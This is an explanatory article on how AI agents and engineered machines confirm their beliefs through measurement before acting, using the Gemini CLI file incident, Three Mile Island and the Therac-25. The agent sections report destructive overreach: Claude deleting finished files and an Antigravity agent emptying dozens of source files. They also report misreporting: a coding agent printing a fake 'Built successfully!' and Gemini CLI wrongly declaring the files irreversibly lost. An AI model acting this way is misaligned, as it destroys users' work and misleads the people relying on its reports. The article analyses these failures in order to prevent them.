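# Checking an AI agent's beliefs about the world against sensor evidence before it acts

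## What it means to check a belief before acting

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot or a program that runs commands on someone's computer. An agent acts on its beliefs about its surroundings, which can be wrong, out of date, or untested. Errors in these beliefs are usually harmless, but sometimes a sensible action based on a false belief does damage that checking first would have prevented. For example, a robot arm might come down where a table stood yesterday, although the table has since been moved.

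Control engineers have dealt with unchecked assumptions for as long as they have built machines that move by themselves, and they do it by comparing the assumption with a measurement. Language-model agents have brought the same problem into ordinary software. In such an agent, a large language model (a program trained to continue text) writes a command, a computer runs it, and the result is added to the model's input before the model writes the next command.

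### The Gemini CLI case

Google's Gemini CLI is an agent of this kind that works through typed commands. On 21 July 2025, it lost the files of Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware. Gupta describes himself as a "curious product manager", not a developer, according to Mashable as quoted by Slashdot. He had only asked the program to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

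Gemini CLI printed that it could not rename the folder it was running in. It then ran mkdir, a command that creates a folder, to make the new one next to the old one. Next it ran a move command with an asterisk, which stands for every file in the current folder. The files left the old folder, but no new folder appeared on Gupta's desktop. When he asked the program to reverse the moves, it found nothing to move back, and it eventually printed that it had lost his data and that the failure was irreversible.

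WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's published analysis. According to Gupta, the program failed to create a folder but carried on as if it had succeeded. When the destination folder does not exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead. Each file therefore took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. The program never read the disk to confirm that the folder was there.

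Much of this is probably wrong. Gupta himself warned that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI, according to readers who quoted him in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. Microsoft documents that move prompts before overwriting anything, except inside a batch script, and mentions no chain of overwrites. Two readers in the discussion pointed out that move stops with an error when it is given many files and a destination folder that doesn't exist; another thought that it creates the folder. In PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, "move" runs a different command, Move-Item, according to tldr's *move*, a short command summary. Microsoft says that with Move-Item, the first file takes the missing folder's name, an error follows, and the other files stay where they were. None of these behaviors would destroy a folder's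 worth of files.

Gupta later found the files in the root of the C: drive after a deeper search and apologised for the alarm, according to the last comment in the discussion, which quotes his message on GitHub, where he had filed his bug report. The quotation is second-hand, but it fits another reader's guess that the folder had been created in a different place. In the command Gemini CLI used, two dots stood for "the folder above this one". If the tool ran the command from some other starting folder, the two dots led somewhere other than the desktop. Other coding agents have gone wrong in this way. In *Cursor unable to read files*, a thread on the forum of the Cursor code editor, the person answering a complaint about misplaced code suspected that the agent was starting from the editor's installation folder instead of the user's project.

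Two public registers nevertheless include the first account. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* gives Gupta's report that the files were permanently deleted, and the OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated entry, lists irreversible data loss.

The corrected case is more instructive because it contains two untested assumptions. The program wrongly acted as if the files had gone into a folder on the desktop. Later it reported that the files no longer existed, when they still did. That second error reached the user and then the press before anyone had searched the whole drive.

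### State, observation and belief

The *state* is the set of facts about the world that determine what an action will do. In Gupta's case, it included which folders existed and which folder the two dots referred to. An *observation* is whatever a sensor, tool or screen returns, such as the replies to mkdir and move, or a listing of the old folder. An observation may be partial, noisy or late. A *belief* is what the agent takes the state to be, ideally with a probability attached.

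A robot usually holds its beliefs as a *state estimate*, a set of named variables that a designer chose, such as position in metres. A language-model agent seldom has such variables, so an observer has to infer its beliefs from what it writes and does. For example, a program that moves files to a folder is acting on the belief that the folder exists, though calling this a belief doesn't imply that the program has an inner life.

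A *precondition* is a fact that must hold for an action to have its intended effect. One precondition of the move is that the folder exists where the user means. Moving files is a *write action*, an action that changes the environment. Listing a folder's contents is a *probe*, a read-only action used to learn about the state.

An agent works in *open loop* if it acts without taking measurements along the way, and in *closed loop* if it measures and adjusts. Gemini CLI's run was partly closed loop. After the asterisk command, which covered only files, the program found that the subfolders were still in the old folder and went on to move them one by one. It had checked the old folder but not the destination. The old folder would have no files in it whether they had arrived safely, gone to the wrong place or been destroyed, so the program's observation, though accurate, was not enough to determine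 which had happened.

### Predict, observe, correct, act

*Agents Modeling the World*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes two extremes in how an agent can use its senses. At one extreme, the agent ignores them and works out the present state from the last known state and its own actions since, which navigators call dead reckoning. A robot can do this for a while by counting its wheel turns, but wheels slip or differ slightly from their specified diameter, and the errors add up until the position estimate is useless. At the other extreme, the agent reacts only to what it currently senses and keeps no model of the world. It doesn't accumulate errors this way, but it has no information about important things that are out of view.

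Practical systems usually combine the two in a repeating cycle. The agent uses its current belief and the action it has just taken to predict the new state and, from that, what its sensors should return. It then takes a reading, compares it with the prediction, and shifts its belief towards the reading by an amount that depends on how much it can trust each. It uses the corrected belief to choose its next action.

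For example, a robot might believe from its wheel count that it has driven 2 metres down a corridor, while a range finder pointed at the end wall indicates 1.8 metres. The belief should move almost all the way to 1.8 if the range finder is accurate to a centimetre and the floor is slippery, but much less if dust has been interfering with the range finder. Kalman filtering is the standard way to calculate how far to move the belief when both kinds of error are well understood.

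The agent has to make its prediction before it takes the reading, so that it has something to compare the reading with. An agent that lists a folder without predicting what should be in it learns little from the list. Prediction also reduces the work of looking. Poole and Mackworth give an example from vision, in which a robot that has predicted where a landmark should appear in the camera image can search only that small patch.

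In most problems, an agent cannot first settle on the best picture of the world and only then ask what to do, because how good the picture has to be depends on how the agent will use it. The belief that a folder with a given name probably exists is good enough for listing the folder's contents, but not nearly good enough for moving the only copy of somebody's work there.

### When the evidence comes in

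An agent can use evidence before it chooses an action, just before the action runs, while it runs, and afterwards. Gupta's case shows that these times are not interchangeable.

Before choosing, Gemini CLI could have checked which folder it was in. One command prints the full path of the current folder, and another converts the two dots into a full path. If the starting folder was the problem, this check would have revealed it before anything moved. It might also have changed the plan. One reader of the session log noticed that the program had repeatedly printed that it could see and touch only files inside the project folder. The destination was above that folder, so according to those messages the program would be unable to check the files after moving them. A destination inside the project folder would have avoided this problem.

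The obvious check just before the move is whether the destination folder exists. On Gupta's original account, it did not, so this check would have prevented the whole incident. On the later account, mkdir had created the folder in the wrong place, and the check might well have passed. A check that repeats the action's mistake tends to pass, and one that used the same relative path (`..`) from the same wrong starting folder would have found the misplaced folder. Only a check that used the desktop's full path would have correctly failed.

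Robots get most of their protection while an action is running, because a movement takes time and a sensor can interrupt it. A command that moves files is harder to interrupt because it may finish in a fraction of a second. The nearest equivalent is for the agent to move one file, check that it is at its new address, and only then move the rest. In Gemini CLI's run, checking the destination between the asterisk command and the separate moves of the subfolders would have been too late to protect the files, but in time to protect the subfolders.

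After an action, the agent can check its belief by reading back what the action should have produced. Gemini CLI's documentation advises users to do this after an edit by rereading the file or, better, by running the project's tests. WinBuzzer, following Gupta, attributes the whole failure to the lack of such a "read-after-write" check on mkdir. In a chain of commands, the check after one action can also be the check before the next, because a listing taken after the folder is created is also taken before the move.

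The usefulness of a check made after an action depends on whether the action can be undone. If the files had really overwritten one another, Gupta would only have learned of the loss by reading back after the move, without being able to reverse it. In fact, the files still existed. Searching the whole drive for one of the file names would have found them, and the false report that they had been destroyed could have been avoided.

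### Three faults that look alike

Someone who sees only the result, a damaged project and a program that has reported success, cannot tell which of several things went wrong.

The agent may never have looked. Gemini CLI and its destination folder belong here, on either version of the story.

An agent can also look at the evidence and still act on a mistaken belief. Another user in the Hacker News discussion gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a to-do list with the database code already ticked off. Claude deleted the finished files and wrote the code again. When the user asked why, it replied that it had thought the task was still open, so it deleted the files it saw in the directory. Other readers reasonably objected that a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is a plausible reconstruction, not a record of causes. But the tick was on the list, and finding files in a supposedly empty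 directory should have made Claude doubt that the task was still open. Researchers use the term "belief inertia" for the tendency to hold on to a belief despite contrary observations.

An agent can also hold a *stale belief*, one that was true when observed but has since become false because the world changed. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool describes a session in which the project had built successfully, meaning that the source code had compiled into a working program. The agent then ran a command that opened each source file for writing, which empties the file, before reading its contents. The command damaged about 54 files, reducing many to a single line break, and a comparison with the saved version showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines. The build result was accurate when the agent observed it, but it described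 files that the agent had since wiped. With a robot, the change more often comes from outside, such as when a person moves a crate, and the risk grows with the delay between looking and acting.

The session log usually shows which fault occurred. It contains either no reading of the relevant fact, a reading that contradicts the next action, or a reading that agreed with the action when it was taken but was out of date by the time the agent acted. Each fault needs a different fix. An instruction to look more often helps an agent that never looked. It does little for an agent that looks and carries on regardless, because that agent needs a rule that makes the action depend on the reading. If the reading was out of date, the agent has to repeat it close to the action, or something has to stop the state from changing in between.

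### A file listing as a sensor reading

A file listing is like a sensor reading because it gives the agent a report about the state rather than direct access to it. A range finder sends out a pulse, times the echo and calculates a distance using assumptions such as the speed of sound. Its reading covers one direction at one instant. A file listing covers one folder at one instant, and both depend on systems that can fail. A listing can also leave things out. For example, PowerShell's ordinary listing command skips hidden files unless the user asks for them. Users in the Hacker News discussion reported agents that received only part of a command's output, or no sign that the command had failed.

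Software tools most resemble physical sensors when they return nothing. A range finder that detects no echo may be facing open space or a curtain that absorbed the pulse, and an empty search result is ambiguous in the same way. *Glob file search returns zero results when target_directory is on another drive*, also from the Cursor forum, describes a search tool that found no files on a second drive although an ordinary listing showed them. Someone replied that this was a known issue and advised having the agent search through the terminal instead. In *grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths*, a user on Google's developer forum describes a text search that failed silently in a similar way. The agent concluded from the empty result that a function did not exist, then damaged existing code.

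These two bugs also show the limits of comparing file searches to range finders. Much of a range finder's error is scatter around the true value, so averaging several readings gives a better estimate than taking one. The faulty searches gave the same wrong answer every time under the same conditions, so repeating them would not have helped. In the Cursor case, it helped to use a second tool that reached the files through different code. A distance reading that is off by two centimetres is also still nearly right, but a file one folder away from where the agent expects it is missing from that location, and the agent cannot correct its belief by moving it part of the way. However, a file listing that works properly is exact, while a range finder always has some error.

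A tool's reply can also be about something other than the belief being checked. When mkdir finishes without an error, that is evidence about the command, but it doesn't establish that a folder is now on the user's desktop. In Gupta's case, the command may well have finished without an error even though the folder wasn't there. A software agent can even produce its own readings, which a robot ordinarily can't do with its range finder. One user in the discussion watched a coding agent fail to get a program running and then run echo, a command that prints whatever text follows it, with the text "Built successfully!" The terminal printed those words in the same form as any other tool's reply.

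## How engineered machines confirm position before they move

Like mkdir, a machine can carry out a command without producing the result the user wanted. Engineers therefore distinguish between a part's *commanded position*, where the controller has ordered it to go, and its *measured position*, where a sensor detects it. The two can differ if, for example, the motor runs but the part stays still because a clutch is slipping or a stone is in the way.

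### Finding home

Most robot joints and machine-tool slides carry an encoder, a sensor that turns movement into an electrical signal. An incremental encoder emits a pulse for each small step of travel, and the controller counts the pulses. Brooks Automation's *Introduction to Homing the Robot* describes these encoders as very accurate for relative position but lacking a fixed reference. The count gives the distance an arm has moved since counting began, but not where it started. The two dots in Gemini CLI's command likewise gave a location relative to a starting point without identifying that starting point.

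A power cut destroys the reference, so the calculated position no longer matches the real position of the slide, according to *Fundamentals of Positioning*, a chapter in a machine-tool manual. The error may not be visible in the controller. According to Rockwell Automation's *APR Behavior for IncrementalEncoders*, the position reads 0 after a power cycle, and losing the reference this way doesn't generate the fault that other such losses do. Zero is a plausible position, so a program that treated it as a measurement could drive the machine to the wrong place. The controller therefore needs a separate record of whether the axis has a reference, which Rockwell's controllers keep in the homed bit.

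The remedy is *homing*, a short routine that moves the machine until it reaches something at a fixed location. A drive manual from Beckhoff, an automation company, describes the steps. The axis starts from a random position and travels towards a reference cam, a piece of metal that trips a switch. When the switch trips, the axis stops, reverses and backs away until the signal drops. The controller then sets its counter to a known value, usually zero, and counts from there. Robots often add a refinement, which Brooks Automation's *Introduction to the Homing Methods* describes. The axis first finds a limit switch, then moves back to the next index mark on the encoder, which generally gives a more accurate home.

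Homing is an unusual check because the machine has to move to find out where it is. This changes the state being measured, so homing isn't strictly a probe. It also runs without some of the usual protection. Beckhoff notes in another manual that the controller does not monitor an axis against its software limits, which are stopping points defined by position, until homing has succeeded. That is a good reason to move slowly, as in the home search described by the trade magazine Design World.

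An absolute encoder avoids the homing routine at power-up. Once a technician has adjusted it, the controller recovers the machine's reference as soon as it reads the encoder, according to *R1*, the referencing chapter of another machine-tool manual. This matters when the axes cannot safely move, such as when a drill is still inside a workpiece. Design World points out that someone still has to find home in the ordinary way, usually once, when the machine is commissioned. The encoder then preserves the result through power cuts. If a mechanic later refitted the motor at a different angle, the encoder would keep supplying the old reference, which would now be wrong.

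### Points, locks and signals

Railway points, called switches in the United States, are movable rails that send a train one way or the other. If they stop halfway or shift under the wheels, the train can derail. A bolt called the facing point lock therefore has to hold them in place once they have moved, and a separate set of contacts, called the detection, has to confirm that they are on the correct side and locked.

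Each of these steps can fail on its own. Network Rail's *Intermittent/Obscure Failure Guide* (2021), written for maintenance staff on Britain's railways, has separate instructions for a motor that runs without moving the points, for points that move but do not lock, and for points that lock but are not detected. In the last case the rails may be in the right position, but the signalling still treats the route as unsafe because it has no evidence otherwise.

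RailSafe publishes procedures for an Australian rail network. On the control panels they cover, a flashing light means that a set of points has no detection. The points may be out of position, still moving, or not locked. The light doesn't show which, but the decision to let a train through doesn't depend on knowing.

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the signal at a movable rail bridge protected by interlocking cannot show "proceed" until the bridge is locked and the track lines up. The locking parts must be within one inch of their proper positions and the rails within three-eighths of an inch of correct alignment. The equipment that controls the signal enforces these conditions, so a signaller who wrongly believes that the bridge is closed still cannot clear the signal.

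When points fail to respond, the signaller first blocks their use and then tries to have someone inspect them. RailSafe's *Responding to faulty points* calls for clamping and locking the points by hand even if staff are only unsure whether the locking mechanism works. The equipment that confirms the points' position is also inspected. ARTC's *Facing Point Lock and Detection Testing* (2023), a standard from another Australian track operator, specifies a gauge for testing the lock and the detection. Network Rail sensibly requires someone to investigate why if a technician has to adjust the lock to make it pass. Otherwise, the adjustment might restore the confirmation without fixing the fault.

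### Select before operate

In an electrical substation, a circuit breaker connects or disconnects a line, and several computers may be able to command it. Closing the breaker while someone is repairing the line can put current through it. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, therefore treats an operation as a sequence of messages. According to the control-system manual *IEC 61850 control model* from WinCC OA, a program cannot move a switch on a protection device just by writing the desired value to it.

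The strictest version is "select before operate with enhanced security". *Line differential protection RED650 2.2 IEC*, the manual for a protection relay, sets out a successful close command:

1. The client, meaning the computer that wants to close the breaker, sends a select request. The device reserves the breaker and acknowledges the selection.
2. The client sends the operate command with the requested position, coded 10 for closed. The device checks the command and acknowledges it.
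3. The breaker's reported position changes to 00, which means that it is between its end positions, and then to 10.
4. The device sends a termination message and releases the reservation.

The acknowledgement in the second step corresponds to mkdir finishing without an error. It shows that the device has accepted the command, but the breaker may not have moved yet. Evidence of the breaker's position arrives in the third step. The separate code for "in between" is useful because a one-bit signal would have to report a half-closed breaker as either open or closed.

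Schneider Electric's *Control Models* explains that selecting a control before operating it prevents other devices from operating it while it remains selected. Selection does not confirm position. The "enhanced security" option adds a message reporting whether the operation succeeded, and a designer can use either feature without the other. According to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*, this option also makes the control object, the part of the device that handles the command, supervise the status value. NettedAutomation's *What is "Control with Enhanced Security"?* (2015) describes the name as misleading because the option has nothing to do with cyber security.

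The standard also allows direct control, which skips the selection step. The WinCC OA documentation describes this as suitable for a local object, or for an external one where the supervision information is not critical to the client, and warns that direct control cannot prevent conflicts when several clients write at once. So even in substations, engineers use the full sequence only for operations that justify it.

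### Interlocks

An interlock is a device that keeps a machine safe without relying on the operator. A familiar example is the interlock on a guard over moving blades. OSHAcademy's *Introduction to Machine Guarding*, a course from a private training company, describes how opening an interlocked guard shuts off or disengages the power, and the machine cannot start again until the guard is back in place. A program that wrongly concludes the guard is closed therefore cannot start the blades.

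An interlock's design has to account for its own failures. Some guards also lock, so that nobody can open them while the machine is still slowing down. According to the trade magazine Drives and Controls, a lock that protects people must stay locked if the power fails. For instance, a spring can hold it shut until electricity releases it. A broken wire then leaves the door locked, which is inconvenient but much safer than letting someone reach moving machinery.

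Tampering is a harder problem. A worker who finds an interlock slow may tape down its switch, so the machine receives a "closed" signal while the guard is open. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for these devices, now in its third edition, treats this as a design matter. Its scope, as reproduced in BSI's *Safety of machinery*, includes minimising the possibility of defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The standard also covers trapped-key systems, in which the same key switches off the power and opens the gate, so one person cannot easily open the gate without first switching off the power. Interlocks also need periodic tests. In an account of an earlier edition, SHP, a health and safety magazine, reported a monthly test for systems at the highest reliability level and a yearly one for the level below.

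All four practices rely on measuring the machine instead of assuming that a command worked, and they prevent normal operation until confirmation arrives. A dead wire, a missing signal or a part in the wrong place therefore keeps the train waiting or the blades still. The check is also usually separate from whatever decides on the action. For example, a signaller chooses the route but doesn't decide whether the points are locked. Homing is a partial exception because the controller runs its own search, although the switch it searches for is a separate piece of hardware fixed to the machine.

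### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the reactor cooling system of Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as designed to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water continued to escape.

A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators relied on it and did not heed other indications, and the reactor kept losing coolant for more than two hours. The panel displayed the commanded position, but the operators read it as the measured one. The light was working as designed, so testing the bulb or the wiring would have found nothing wrong.

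The light was only part of the accident. An emergency system had automatically started pumping water into the reactor at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut this to under 100 because the water level in the pressurizer, the tank below the valve, was high and they feared that the system was filling up completely. According to the commission, the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the pumps alone. The high level was a real measurement, but the operators wrongly took it to mean that the system as a whole had enough water. A measurement of the wrong thing can mislead in much the same way as a command.

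The same kind of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, where the operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. The plant was running at 9 percent power, and closing a second valve, the block valve, stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither passed the lesson on to other plants.

Afterwards, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission called for every control room to show the positions of relief and safety valves, as its *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, evaluated acoustic sensors as one way to check a valve. They attach to the outside of the valve or its pipe and detect the noise of escaping steam, which is far louder than the background noise of a tightly shut valve. Their readings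 don't depend on the command sent to the valve, and they detect the flow itself, which is what the operators most needed to know about.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, regulators' files and the manufacturer's correspondence.

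The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment at a metal target, and a filter evened out the resulting beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In its third position, called field light, the turntable held a mirror and a lamp so that the operator could aim the machine, and no beam was supposed to come on. Three switches reported the turntable's position to the computer. On earlier machines, physical interlocks had kept the beam from turning on when the turntable was in the wrong place. The manufacturer, AECL, replaced many of those interlocks with software checks on the Therac-25.

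On 17 January 1987, a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, was due to receive a total of 86 rads. The operator put the turntable in the field-light position to check the alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it to the treatment position. The console displayed "beam ready", but the turntable was still at field light when the operator turned on the beam. The console showed no dose, the machine paused, and the operator pressed the key to proceed. AECL's later measurements suggest that the patient received 8,000 to 10,000 rads over the two attempts. The patient died in April of complications from the overdose, though he already had terminal cancer.

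The software checked the turntable's position, but it skipped the check at regular intervals. During setup, one routine ran several hundred times while it waited for everything to be ready, and on each pass it added one to a variable called Class3. If Class3 was zero, a second routine skipped the position check. Otherwise, it checked the turntable and recorded a fault if the turntable was in the wrong place.

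Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 takes it back to 0, so on every 256th pass the software did not check the turntable. Leveson and Turner explain that the operator gave the "set" command exactly when this happened. The software recorded no fault and allowed the treatment.

The meaning of zero matters more here than the well-known overflow. Zero in Class3 meant that the settings were consistent, and zero in a second variable, which held the recorded faults, meant that everything was ready. Neither value required a measurement. A railway signal, by contrast, stays at stop until the detection supplies positive evidence. AECL fixed the overflow by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on every pass. This made the check run every time, but on its own it didn't change the rule that no recorded fault means "go".

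The bug was also hard to find by testing. If the command's timing was effectively random, the fault would have appeared roughly once in 256 attempts under the same conditions. AECL's engineers tested the machine after the accident, found it apparently working perfectly, and spent a week on the hardware before they looked at the software.

An earlier accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, had led AECL to suspect one of the turntable's switches. The company redesigned the position signal to survive the failure of any one switch and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought that the software fault found at Yakima had probably caused the Hamilton overdose, though Leveson and Turner treat this as speculation. If the official was right, a better sensor would not have fixed the problem, because the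 software ignored the sensor on some passes. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL announced one only in February 1987, after the second Yakima accident.

The strongest evidence for an independent check comes from an older machine, the Therac-20. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, had died after a different bug in the Therac-25, which left the turntable and beam settings inconsistent when the operator edited the prescription quickly. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found the same bug in his Therac-20. He had noticed that its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. The students made unusual edits that caused the software to set the machine up wrongly, but separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. This is only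 a rough controlled comparison, because the two machines differed in other ways too.

Operators could also resume treatment too easily after a pause, by pressing a single key up to five times. One clinic saw 40 minor malfunctions on some days, and frequent harmless pauses train operators to override them. Canada's regulator asked AECL to make the relevant faults stop the treatment altogether, but AECL reduced the five retries to three.

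### What carries over to an open environment

These machines have an advantage over a general-purpose agent because people could list in advance nearly everything that needed checking. The Therac-25's turntable had three proper positions and a switch for each. A set of railway points has two positions and a lock. A movable bridge does the same thing every day, so a regulator can specify its alignment to a fraction of an inch.

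The agent that moved Gupta's files had no such list of preconditions. The move needed the right destination folder, enough free space, and no files of the same name that it would overwrite. Another task an hour later would have different preconditions, and some would become obvious only after something had gone wrong. There is also no switch that detects whether a folder is the one the user meant, so the agent has to choose a command that helps it find out.

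Three Mile Island suggests that the precedent weakens, even within engineering, once a plant enters a state its designers did not list. The operators misunderstood the plant's condition even though they had far more readings than they could use. Several instruments went off their scales during the accident, more than 100 alarms sounded in its early stages, and the emergency procedure did not explain that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve.

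Stopping isn't always safe. A train can wait at a red signal, but a reactor needs cooling whether or not its operators understand its condition. Most software tasks are more like the train, since leaving a file where it is does no harm, but an agent that stops halfway through a database change may leave the data worse than before.

The distinction between a command and its measured result applies fully to AI agents. An agent can treat a tool's reply as an acknowledgement and then look for the result. It can also keep "not checked" separate from both "true" and "false". That separation would have prevented the Yakima accident, and a position of 0 after a power cut shows why it is necessary. An agent can do the equivalent of homing by confirming its current folder whenever it starts up, restarts or loses part of its history. Software can reserve a file while changing it, much as a substation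 client reserves a breaker. A rule outside the language model can block a write action until the reading arrives, as a guard switch holds back a motor.

An agent cannot take its list of things to check from this precedent. Railway engineers decided what to check before the first train ran, but an agent has to decide again for each task, while it works, and confirming everything would be impractical.

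## Choosing which beliefs to check and when a look is worth its cost

Most of an agent's beliefs have no bearing on its next action, so an agent that cannot check them all can start with the ones that do. A robot about to push a box through a doorway needs the door to be open, but it can ignore a window in another room. The agent lists the action's preconditions and marks each one that is uncertain, that may have changed since it was last observed, or that would cause serious problems if the agent were wrong about it. A precondition that meets all three criteria is the first candidate to check.

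Planning programs have used written preconditions for more than fifty years. The best-known early example is STRIPS, a planner from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how STRIPS represents each action by its preconditions, the facts the action makes true, and the facts it makes false. For example, before the robot can push a box through a door, the box has to be pushable and next to the door, the robot has to be next to the box, and the door has to be open and lead to the right room.

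Some of these preconditions need checking more often than others. A door keeps connecting the same two rooms, so checking that once is enough for years. Whether the robot is next to the box is less certain, because its position estimate drifts as its wheels slip. The belief that the door is open becomes outdated fastest, because anyone walking past can close it. The damage from a mistake depends on the load, since bumping into a closed door would break a tray of glassware but not a cardboard box.

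The list also has to be complete. In the paper's introductory example, going through a door requires only that the robot is in the first room and that the door connects the two rooms. The version used in the experiments also requires that the door is open and that the robot is next to it. A program with the shorter list would never check whether the door is open.

### PLANEX and the rest of the plan

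SRI built STRIPS for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes around a set of rooms between 1966 and 1972. Shakey had a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors, and a computer controlled it by radio. STRIPS planned the robot's actions, and a second program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried them out.

After each step, PLANEX had to check whether the rest of the plan still applied. Making a new plan every time would have made this check unnecessary, but Fikes and colleagues thought it would take too much computing time. On their computer, STRIPS took about two minutes to find a four-step plan and more than twelve to find one with seven steps.

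PLANEX used a *triangle table* instead. This is a triangular grid that records which facts each step needs and whether an earlier step supplies them or they were true at the start. For any point in the plan, the table gives the facts that must be true now for the remaining steps to work. Fikes and colleagues call this set of facts a *kernel*. In one of their examples, the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. In simplified form, the kernels are:

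| Facts that must be true now | Remaining steps |
|---|---|
| The box is in room 1 | None |
| The robot and the box are in room 2, and the door connects the rooms | Push the box through the door |
| The robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and the door connects the rooms | Go through the door, then push the box back through it |

PLANEX works backwards from the goal. It tests rows from the top down until it finds one whose facts are all true. It carries out the first of that row's remaining steps, then searches again from the top. If someone has already moved the box to room 1, PLANEX stops. If the push fails and the box is still in room 2 with the robot, PLANEX repeats the push. If no row is true, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

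The kernels also show which facts are worth checking. SRI's model of Shakey's surroundings typically contained about 160 statements, but the fetching plan depended on only a few of them at a time.

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes a longer example, which is an anticipated scenario and not a real run. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its model has one of them in the wrong place, leaves out another box that is in the way, and lists a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unlisted box, takes a picture, adds the box to the model and drives around it. It then reaches the place where the model puts the first box, touches nothing, and takes another picture. The picture shows that the box is already next to the second of the three, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. When the robot finds the door closed, STRIPS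 plans a route through two other doors.

The example also shows a serious limitation of PLANEX, which tests its kernels against the stored model, not directly against the sensors. The plan passed the test for an open door because the model listed the door as open, and the robot discovered that it was closed only when it got there. A kernel test can therefore confirm that a plan fits the agent's beliefs even when those beliefs are false.

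An early design for one of Shakey's movement routines, reprinted from the project's reports in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), partly fixed this. The routine classes doors as open, closed or unknown, and the robot takes a picture when it is near an unknown one. However, a door listed as open in the model counts as open, no matter how old the observation is. The designers expected that acting on a wrong model would often expose the error. That was sensible for a slow robot with touch sensors in a room full of boxes, but an agent that deletes data because it wrongly believes a backup exists would discover the error too late.

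### Whether to look at all

People who design agents have given several different answers to whether an agent should check before it acts.

An agent could always check its beliefs before acting. Railway signalling and guarded machinery work this way, at least for the conditions their designers listed. The best argument for this approach is that an agent deciding whether to skip a check has to rely on the belief the check would test. An operator who is wrongly certain that the points are locked will see no need to look. A fixed rule removes that decision. It works well when the list of conditions is short, readings take little time or effort, and an accident would be terrible. In an open-ended task, however, the agent could spend most of its time checking, and some checks would raise false alarms.

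Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that robots should store very little information about their surroundings and sense them continually instead. He called this using "the world as its own model". He built robots from layers that each connected sensing fairly directly to movement. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Such a robot has few stale beliefs because it stores so little information.

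Brooks objected to the detailed central model that systems like Shakey maintained. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, a later article about his work, quotes him as saying that critics often accused him of opposing all representation, a charge he rejected. His approach works best when the relevant facts are in view and sensing takes almost no effort, as with a ring of sonar sensors around a moving robot. It helps less when the robot has to open a drawer to see what is inside, or when each look uses up one of a software agent's steps.

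A third group acts on the best available estimate as if it were true, and for some problems no other policy does better.

### When the best estimate is enough

Control engineers call this approach *certainty equivalence*. It is optimal when three conditions hold. The system is linear, meaning the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control, plus noise. The noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows the bell curve. The cost is quadratic, meaning it grows with the square of the distance from the target and the square of the control effort.

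A one-step example shows why this works. A robot wants to stop at a mark that is a distance $x$ away, and it chooses how far to drive, $u$. The cost is $(x-u)^2 + ru^2$, where $r$ sets the price of effort. The robot doesn't know $x$, but it has an estimate $\hat{x}$ that is right on average, and the error has variance $\sigma^2$. The expected cost is then

$$(\hat{x}-u)^2 + \sigma^2 + ru^2.$$

The uncertainty adds the same amount, $\sigma^2$, to the cost for every choice of $u$. The best choice is therefore $u = \hat{x}/(1+r)$, as it would be if the robot knew that the distance was $\hat{x}$. If effort is not penalised ($r = 0$) and the estimate is 1.8 metres, the robot should drive 1.8 metres, whether the estimate is accurate to a centimetre or to half a metre.

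Over many steps, the result also depends on the robot being unable to learn more by driving differently. This is true in a linear system because the robot knows its own commands and can subtract their effects, so its remaining uncertainty develops the same way however it drives. Gaussian noise makes the best estimate easy to calculate with a Kalman filter.

Certainty equivalence fails when some losses are irreversible. Suppose there is a staircase ten centimetres past the mark. A quadratic cost treats stopping ten centimetres too far and ten centimetres short as equally bad, but the robot falls down the stairs only if it goes too far. A robot whose estimate is accurate to a centimetre can drive to the mark, while one that could be off by twenty centimetres should stop well short or measure again. An agent that treats its best estimate as certain has no reason to do either. It would also delete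 a folder that is probably a copy, however valuable the folder would be if it were the original.

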